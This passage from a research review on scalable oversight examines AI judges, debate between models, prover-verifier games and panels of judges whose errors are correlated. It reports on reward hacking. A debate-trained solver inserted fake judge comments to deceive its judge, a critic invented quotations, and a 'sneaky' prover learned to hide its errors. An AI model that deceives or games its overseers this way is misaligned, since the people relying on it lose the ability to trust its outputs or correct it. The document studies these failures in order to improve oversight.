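Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge in the table from the debaters' own family, and it lost more accuracy than any of the other large models. But a preference for Claude's style can't easily explain this, because both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5 and the preference would have helped both sides. Rahman and colleagues also had two copies of one model, GPT-4o, debate each other. GPT-4o judged these debates with 69.8% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from another family, with 70.7%.

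A debate between two copies of one model therefore offers some protection against a judge's preference for a particular model's style. It offers none if the debater on the wrong side adopts a style the judge prefers. It also does not help if the judge and the debaters share a mistaken belief, although one debater at least has to argue against that belief.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) had five models judge debates in which one of the five argued against a copy of itself. The debates were about questions with no agreed answer, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and the judges could declare a tie. The table shows how often they did.

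| Judge | Ties when both debaters were copies of the judge | Ties when the debaters were another model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8% | 9–11% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 33–40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 20–27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 62–65% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 32–38% |

The tie rate depended heavily on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters. Radharapu and colleagues say this is compatible with models preferring their own outputs, but it is not evidence for that, because a judge could declare the same number of ties with every set of debaters and still choose different winners. To detect a preference for familiar arguments, researchers would need debates between two different models, with each model arguing each side in turn.

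*Re-Search* (2026) has some evidence that AI judges favor models from their own family. In a game where models compete by asking questions about research ideas, three judges each rated the questioner from their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. This had little effect on the ranking. GPT-5.4 came first under every judge, and the Qwen judge ranked the Qwen model last.

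### Firmer verdicts than answers

Radharapu and colleagues also found that models often take a side as judges on questions that they call debatable when answering directly. GPT-4o gave a neutral answer to 97% of questions about personal taste, but declared a tie in 22.3% of cases when it compared a written argument for each side, and in 62.5% after a full debate. On unsolved questions, such as whether there are parallel universes, Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral 91.7% of the time when answering directly, 7.1% of the time after a debate, and never when comparing two arguments.

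There were exceptions. When asked which of two explanations better fitted a short story, Llama 3.1 8B was neutral 10% of the time when answering and 59% of the time after a debate. A judge can also give a firm verdict without holding a firm belief, just as a teacher can mark one essay higher than another while thinking that the question has no right answer. The judges may have done this, since the paper reports that they gave more weight to the quality of reasoning and presentation than to the side taken.

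These figures describe the judge of a debate, not the debaters, whom the researchers had told to take sides. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that debating models overestimated their chances of winning even against a copy of themselves, when the true probability was exactly 50%. A judge would therefore learn little about a debater's accuracy from its confidence.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuade a judge more easily when they argue for what they already believe. If the debaters share a misconception, the side defending it may therefore have an advantage even before the judge shows a preference.

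### Debaters that learn what the judge likes

Unlike the debaters described above, those in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) learned from the judge's verdicts. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, $r$, and the critic's was $1-r$, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

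When the solver was trained without a critic, it learned to deceive the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less accurate.

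With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its chain of thought and restricting its replies to under 50 words, the critic invented quotations and used bold type and capital letters. Letting the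 solver reply made the verdicts more reliable again, though the solver also used capitals and accused the critic.

This is direct evidence that debaters learn a judge's preferences, but those preferences were for length, emphasis and an authoritative tone. The study doesn't test whether the judge preferred reasoning like its own, and other judges might well have been swayed by the same features. A critic trained with an answer key learned to recognise wrong solutions, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing this judge of the correct verdict.

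People also respond to presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants each read a debate about a detective story and chose the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments in one of four ways: putting a favoured piece of information early (anchoring), making the argument longer, adding jargon or introducing logical fallacies. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On average, rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

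Not all of this is an effect of style. The longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason, anchoring changed where information appeared, and the fallacies changed the logic. Adding jargon came closest to changing only the wording. Its estimated effect was 7.2 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 17.8, so it may have had no effect. None of the four changes was significant on its own. Liu and colleagues also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so changes not selected this way might have a smaller effect.

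Participants who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have made them less susceptible to it. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more likely to call it biased.

The study did not record how participants themselves argue, so it can't distinguish a preference for a style that everyone likes from a preference for one's own style.

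### Solutions trained to be checkable

Researchers can train the judge along with the author instead of keeping the judge fixed. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with models from the GPT-4 family in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors. Their method uses school mathematics problems with known answers and repeats the following steps.

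1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions are correct. It gives each solution a score from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is. In later rounds, it learns from solutions by all the earlier versions of the solver.
2. Train a larger model, the prover, to write solutions in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convincing. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns rewards for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
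3. Return to the first step and train the verifier on the new solutions.

Let $v$ be the verifier's score, and let $q$ be 1 if the solution suits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and 0 otherwise. In the theoretical version of the game, the reward $r(v,q)$ must satisfy

$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0) \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1) \text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

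Suppose the correct answer is 47, and the verifier gives 0.8 to a clear solution ending in 47, 0.2 to a muddled one ending in 47, and 0.9 to a polished one ending in 53. The helpful prover earns the most for the clear solution, less for the muddled one, and the least for the polished wrong one. The sneaky prover earns the most for the polished wrong one.

The sneaky role makes it difficult for the verifier to rely on style. If the verifier gives high scores to numbered steps or a confident tone, the sneaky prover will learn to use them in wrong solutions, and the verifier will need another way to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues' judge never changed, so it could not learn from being fooled. But the game needs an answer key during training, and overseers don't have one for the problems where they most need help.

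When Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only to get right answers, it became the most accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check. The model they started from wrote more legible solutions but made more mistakes. Training with the game produced a model with most of that legibility and some of the gain in accuracy. The researchers call the accuracy lost in exchange for legibility a "legibility tax".

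People became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, even though the only reader used in training was a small model. This suggests that the prover learned more than a style peculiar to GPT-4 models. But people also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The training that makes good solutions easier to check can therefore also produce a model that hides its errors better, so anyone who uses the method has to keep the helpful and sneaky roles separate.

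Making solutions look easy to check isn't enough. Kenton and colleagues prompted a solver to write short numbered steps, without adding a critic, and found that its accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. A legible solution also need not show how the model reached its answer. The prover could find 47 by one method and explain it by another, and a reader could still check the explanation.

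### Explanations that match the reader's reasoning

People who decide whether to follow an AI's advice are also judging its reasoning, and some evidence suggests they prefer advisers who seem to think as they do. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Summerville and colleagues of medical triage (deciding whom to treat first). Both lay participants and military triage experts were more willing to trust an AI, and to delegate decisions to it, if they thought it made medical decisions as they would. They also preferred AIs that ranked ethical considerations as they did.

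This is the evidence most relevant to the claim that people trust reasoning like their own. But it concerns perceived similarity, and an adviser that makes the same decisions as someone will probably seem to that person to reason the same way. Agreeing about whom to treat first, or about which ethical considerations matter most, is also a matter of shared beliefs rather than shared habits of working or writing. The paper also argues that people may not care how an AI reasons when it forecasts the weather or debugs code, and that people with little faith in human reasoning might prefer an AI that thinks differently.

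People may trust an AI more after reading any reasoning, whether or not it resembles theirs. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew an important fact that the AI lacked. They agreed with its advice 77.3% of the time with no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. An experiment that compared reasoning like the participants' own with no reasoning would show the same kind of increase, which researchers could mistake for an effect of similarity.

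People can also trust an AI more without judging its answers any better. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people gave up their first choice when the AI disagreed. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read a written explanation switched in 76.7% of cases when they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 73.3% of cases when following the AI was a mistake.

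A better test would separate the decision from the reasons for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) does this by treating them as two influences on how much people rely on AI advisers. Suppose a medic decides to treat patient A first because A is losing blood fastest. One AI recommends A for the same reason, and another recommends A because A has the best chance of survival. If the medic trusts the first AI more, agreement about the decision can't be the cause. Two other AIs could recommend patient B, one of them because it compared blood loss but misread a chart. If the medic follows the AI that misread the chart more often than the other, its similarity to the medic's own reasoning has made a mistake more persuasive.

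The wording would have to stay equally clear throughout, and the medic would have to record their reasons before the AI gives its own. The analysis could borrow a method from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which measured 57 features of the explanations that AI systems gave to quiz players, then compared the features that predicted whether an answer was right with those that predicted whether players adopted that answer. Similarity to the player's own reasoning could be added as another feature. If it predicted adoption but not accuracy, people would be trusting familiar reasoning more than it deserved.

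## Choosing overseers: other model families and panels

If an overseer tends to miss mistakes it would have made itself, we can choose one that reasons differently or use a panel of several. Either option helps only to the extent that the overseers' errors differ from the solver's and, in a panel, from one another's. Using a different model as the overseer may also have a disadvantage, because a model might have access to information about its own workings that other models lack.

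### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose that $n$ equally accurate judges give verdicts on the same solutions, and that the average correlation between any two judges' errors is $r$. If one judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the error of their average verdict has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

Judges with unrelated errors would achieve the same variance if there were

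$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

of them. This is the effective number of judges. Nine judges are worth nine if $r = 0$ and only one if $r = 1$. If $r = 0.5$, they are worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.5) = 1.8$. As a panel grows, its effective number approaches $1/r$, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand judges are worth less than two independent ones.

The effective number describes how much evidence a panel's votes contain, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. An average correlation can also hide a small group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues created this situation by changing the reference labels. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent, but the majority's decisions became less reliable.

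### The early case for juries

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller ones. Their panel was Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, each from a different company. On one set of factual questions with reference answers, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did (kappa of 0.76 versus 0.63), at a seventh to an eighth of the cost.

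Voting accounts for little of that improvement. Each of the three small judges alone beat GPT-4 on these questions, with kappas of 0.73 to 0.75, and GPT-4 reached 0.73 after the researchers told it not to overthink. The panel did reduce favouritism. On one set of questions, every model that served as a judge rated itself more generously than any other judge did, and pooling the verdicts diluted this bias. Verga and colleagues did not test mathematics or reasoning.

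Pooling judges' verdicts dilutes one judge's preference, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the judges make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, comparing 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement probably comes from tempting wrong options and mistakes in the answer key.

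Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but accuracy could matter more. In the first dataset, sharing a company added about 2 points to the rate of agreement. The regression implies an increase of about 13 points when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although neither company has described a connection between them.

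Kim and colleagues also had single models grade the others, using the judge's own answers as the answer key. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate ones. This method marks a better model wrong wherever that model is right and the judge is wrong, so it fails when the solver is stronger than its overseer.

### Measurements of real panels

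In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. In most of the tests, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations fits a story better. Kohli also tested the panel on choosing the better of two answers, as Hossain and colleagues did with different judges and examples.

| Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority's accuracy |
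|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, seven families (Kohli) | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| The same nine judges | Better of two answers | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| Five small open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | Better of two answers | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Better of two answers | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier judges and the five small ones | Better of two answers | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

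In Kohli's four tests, the panel beat its best member once, by 0.2 points, and did 2.5 to 6.5 points worse in the other three, though nobody can tell which judge is best without an answer key. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. Having the judges reason before their verdicts raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

Some of Kohli's correlation comes from ambiguous questions. The "right" label was the one that most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed about many of the items. If two readings are defensible and all nine models choose the less popular one, they count as sharing an error. For the same reason, ten human labels drawn at random for each item were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least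 80% of people agreed.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent in two studies. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. In Hossain and colleagues' data, frontier judges from different providers averaged a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini judges. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but together they still outperformed every individual judge.

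Combining strong and weak judges increased independence more. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07 on the same comparisons. But the weak judges were wrong more often, and the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three frontier judges alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier judges were much less accurate, and the mixed panel did better than they did (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

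A developer can also replace only the most redundant members. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and allowed one or two substitutions. The best substitutions increased accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of diversity by 25–56%. The removed judges ranked in the top six for accuracy, and their replacements 15th or lower. The researchers searched thousands of panels, so some of the gain in accuracy may be luck. Adding judges indiscriminately achieves much less. All 32 together were worth about two by the formula above, and they estimated the split of human opinion about as well as two to four human labels would.

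### Requiring every judge to agree

For an overseer guarding against harmful mistakes, false acceptances may matter more than average accuracy. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies this priority to database code by accepting it only if every judge on a committee approves, and checks the results by running the code.

Shared errors weaken this rule too. Suppose that two judges each accept a fraction $f$ of wrong solutions, and that the correlation between their verdicts on those solutions is $\rho$. They will both accept a fraction

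$$f^2 + \rho f(1-f).$$

If each of two judges accepts 20% of wrong solutions, requiring both to accept lowers the false acceptance rate to 4% when their verdicts are independent, but only to 12% when the correlation between their verdicts is $\rho = 0.5$. The rule also rejects more correct solutions. Two independent judges that each accept 90% of correct solutions will both accept only 81%.

Another option is to give more weight to judges that the other judges rate highly. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) does this for values such as kindness, and its ranking was close to human judgments. The method assumes that models which behave well by some standard also judge well by it. If most of the panel shares a mistake, though, this method could give the most weight to the judges that make it.

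### Disagreement as a warning

A second model can flag likely errors without an answer key or a written verdict. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), the verifier reads the solver's answer once, and the researchers record the probabilities it gives to each token. They calculate two measures:

- **Cross-model perplexity (CMP)** is the perplexity of the solver's answer for the verifier. It is high when the answer surprises the verifier.
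- **Cross-model entropy (CME)** is the verifier's average uncertainty about each token of the answer, whichever token the solver wrote.

For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a question $x$, the second measure is

$$\mathrm{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \log p(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $w$ runs over all the tokens that could come next and $p$ is the verifier's probability. The table uses invented probabilities for the wrong answer 53 in the counting problem, treating it as a single token.

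| What the verifier expects | CMP of "53" | CME |
|---|---|---|
| 47 (90%), 56 (8%), 53 (2%) | 50 | 0.38 |
| 53 and nine other numbers, each 10% | 10 | 2.30 |
| 53 (90%), 56 (8%), 47 (2%) | 1.1 | 0.38 |

In the first row, the verifier favors the correct answer over the solver's, and CMP is high. In the second, the verifier is uncertain about the answer, which CME shows more clearly than CMP. In the third, the verifier makes the same mistake as the solver, and neither measure detects it.

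Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The next table gives AUROCs for pairs in which the verifier was more than 5 points more accurate than the solver. The AUROC here is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a right one.

| Signal | Factual multiple choice | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
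| CMP | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| CME | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Ask the verifier whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Have the verifier answer, then compare | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Asking these small verifiers directly was little better than guessing, so their probabilities contained information that their verdicts did not. Having the verifier solve the problem worked best, especially in mathematics, but it takes more computation because the verifier has to write a solution.

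Using a different model as the verifier sometimes worked less well than relying on the solver's own uncertainty. When Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty. The two models were almost equally accurate and may have had the same gaps in their knowledge. But even when Qwen was 21 points more accurate than the solver, Llama-3-8B, CMP had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for the solver's perplexity.

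Gorbett and Jana conclude that a different model of the same size can be a good enough verifier on factual multiple-choice questions. Their evidence is limited because models of the same size can differ in capability. In their best same-size pair, which had an AUROC of 0.90, the verifier was 15 points more accurate than the solver. They did not test verifiers weaker than the solver, the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

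CMP can also flag a correct answer because its wording is unusual. Scoring only the final answer should reduce this problem with little loss in performance. When the researchers used CMP to decide which mathematics problems to pass to a stronger model, it scored 0.665 using only the final answer and 0.682 using the whole solution, where 1 is perfect.

### What a model may know about itself

Mistral's own uncertainty predicted its errors better than Qwen's surprise did. Privileged access is a model's supposed advantage in knowing about itself. If it exists, it would be a reason to choose an overseer closely related to the solver.

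Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether a number would be even, without writing the answer first. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, using the same facts about the first model. On new questions, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's. The advantage held only for simple tasks. Models couldn't reliably predict features of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not carry over to related tasks.

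Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, looked for the same advantage in explanations of a model's inner workings. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A". The researchers trained Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and to what. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama's 58.1%. In a second test, where the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations, the figures were 64.0% and 54.1%. Without this training, Qwen scored below 10% on both.

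A closely related model may have the same advantage. The older Llama-3-8B was as good as Llama-3.1-8B itself at describing what Llama-3.1-8B's internal features respond to, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B was worse. Li and colleagues think the advantage depends on how similar the two models' activations are.

Later results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predict it more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would alter an answer, and each predicted the other's changes as well as the other model did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel add in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that some tests of self-knowledge can be solved from the input alone, and that Binder and colleagues' result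 is what one would expect if a model just works out its answer internally and reports a feature of it.

None of these experiments tests whether a model is better at judging its own reasoning, and there is little reason to expect that it would be. A model can correctly predict that it will answer 53 even when 53 is wrong, and verification helps models least when they check their own solutions.

Self-knowledge could help with a different part of oversight, detecting whether a chain of thought omits the real reason for an answer. A chain may support option A without mentioning the hint that decided it, and an outside judge might find nothing wrong. A trained model related to the solver could indicate that the hint mattered. Where possible, though, it is safer to remove the hint and rerun the solver, which is how Li and colleagues obtained their correct answers. That test also doesn't depend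 on a model's self-report being honest.

### Comparing the options

The table compares the main remedies by the cause they address. "Known author" includes how a judge responds when the work appears in its own earlier turn.

| Remedy | Shared errors | Familiar wording | Known author | Extra cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model in a new conversation | Remain | Remains | Largely removed | One more reading | Ten models, mostly on short coding tasks |
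| Reworded solution | Remain | Reduced | Partly hidden | A rewrite, and a check that the meaning is unchanged | Small gains, mostly on multiple-choice answers |
| Same model with a narrower question | Reduced | Untested | Untested | Several more steps | Six small models on medical images |
| Judge from another family | Reduced if its errors differ | Usually reduced | Own-work bias removed, reputations remain | One more model | Many pairs of models, but mostly correlations |
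| Panel of several families | Only unshared errors cancel out | Individual tastes average out, common ones remain | As for a single outside judge | One reading per judge | Several panels, mostly on classification and preferences |
| Cross-model disagreement | Only unshared errors trigger a warning | Unfamiliar wording may cause false alarms | No names needed | One reading, with nothing to write | One study of small models |

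Developers can combine some of the remedies at almost no extra cost by having a judge from another model family read the work in a new conversation with the names removed. A second or third judge is worth adding if its errors correlate only weakly with the first judge's, which a developer has to measure. Hossain and colleagues' method needs about 100 examples with trusted labels. Those examples should resemble the real work, because judges that make different mistakes on everyday questions may make the same ones on proofs.

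### Adding people to a panel

Adding people might give panels of models the independence they lack, but Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels achieve this. Under the formula, nine equally accurate models with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges. Adding a tenth such model would raise this to 1.82. If the tenth judge were instead an equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to the models' errors, the average correlation would fall to 0.4 and the panel would be equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

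Even this wastes most of the person's contribution, because the nine models can easily outvote one person. If the person's vote counted as much as five of the models' votes, the panel would be worth 2.8 independent votes, the models' 1.8 plus one. Real people's errors will not be fully independent of the models' errors, since both find some problems hard and models learn from human writing.

People would have less to review if they were sent only the items on which the models disagree. In Kohli's first test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those. The majority was wrong on about 251 of the other 681. People who reviewed only the disagreements would see about 90% of the errors but would still have to read two-thirds of the items.

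More accurate judges would increase the saving, but they might also increase the share of errors that nobody reviews. The three frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' study were right 91–93% of the time, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. People therefore also need to judge a random sample of the cases on which the models all agree, preferably before seeing the models' verdicts.
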